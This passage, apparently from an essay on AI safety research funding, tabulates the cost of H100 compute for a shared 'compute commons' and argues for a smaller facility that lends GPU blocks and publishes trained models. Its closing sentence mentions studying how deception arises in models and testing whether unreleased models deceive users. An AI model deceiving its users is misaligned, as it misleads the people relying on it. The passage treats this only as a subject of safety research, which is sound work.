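| Facility | H100s running all year | H100-hours a year | Yearly rent at $2.35 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented year, tripled | 2,400 | 21 million | $49 million |
| A commons the size of the cluster that trained GPT-4 | 8,000 | 70 million | $165 million |
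| A commons spending $1 billion a year | 49,000 | 426 million | $1 billion |
| A commons with a tenth of OpenAI's 2025 fleet | 174,000 | 1.5 billion | $3.6 billion |

The compute in the last row would cost about twice what all the field's donors expect to give in 2026, but would be only about 3 percent of OpenAI's likely fleet at the end of that year. Epoch AI argues that even a tenfold disadvantage in compute is probably too much for a company to overcome, although training on a stronger model's outputs can narrow the gap severalfold. A commons that tried to build frontier models would therefore probably fall behind. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions, so a commons with $1 billion a year would spend several years' budget on one.

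The British government's plan for 420 exaFLOPS of computing power, or about 106,000 H100 equivalents, is the closest thing to a funded, shared computing resource. It could supply up to 930 million H100-hours a year by 2030. A 2 percent share for safety research would be nearly 19 million H100-hours, close to the total for the hypothetical year.

For safety research, a smaller facility that shares its GPUs and models would probably achieve more per dollar. It could lend blocks of 128 to 256 linked GPUs for a week at a time and publish every model it trained, along with the data and intermediate versions. Each released model would save the next group a training run, as the *Deep Ignorance* baseline did for Geodesic. At 16,000 H100-hours per model, a thousand H100s running all year could train more than 500 models.

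Selling outsiders access to private models at cost would add no GPU-hours to these totals, but it would be more useful for testing frontier models than the largest facility in the table. A compute commons could study how deception arises in models it had trained itself, but it would need a company's permission to test whether that company's unreleased model deceives users.
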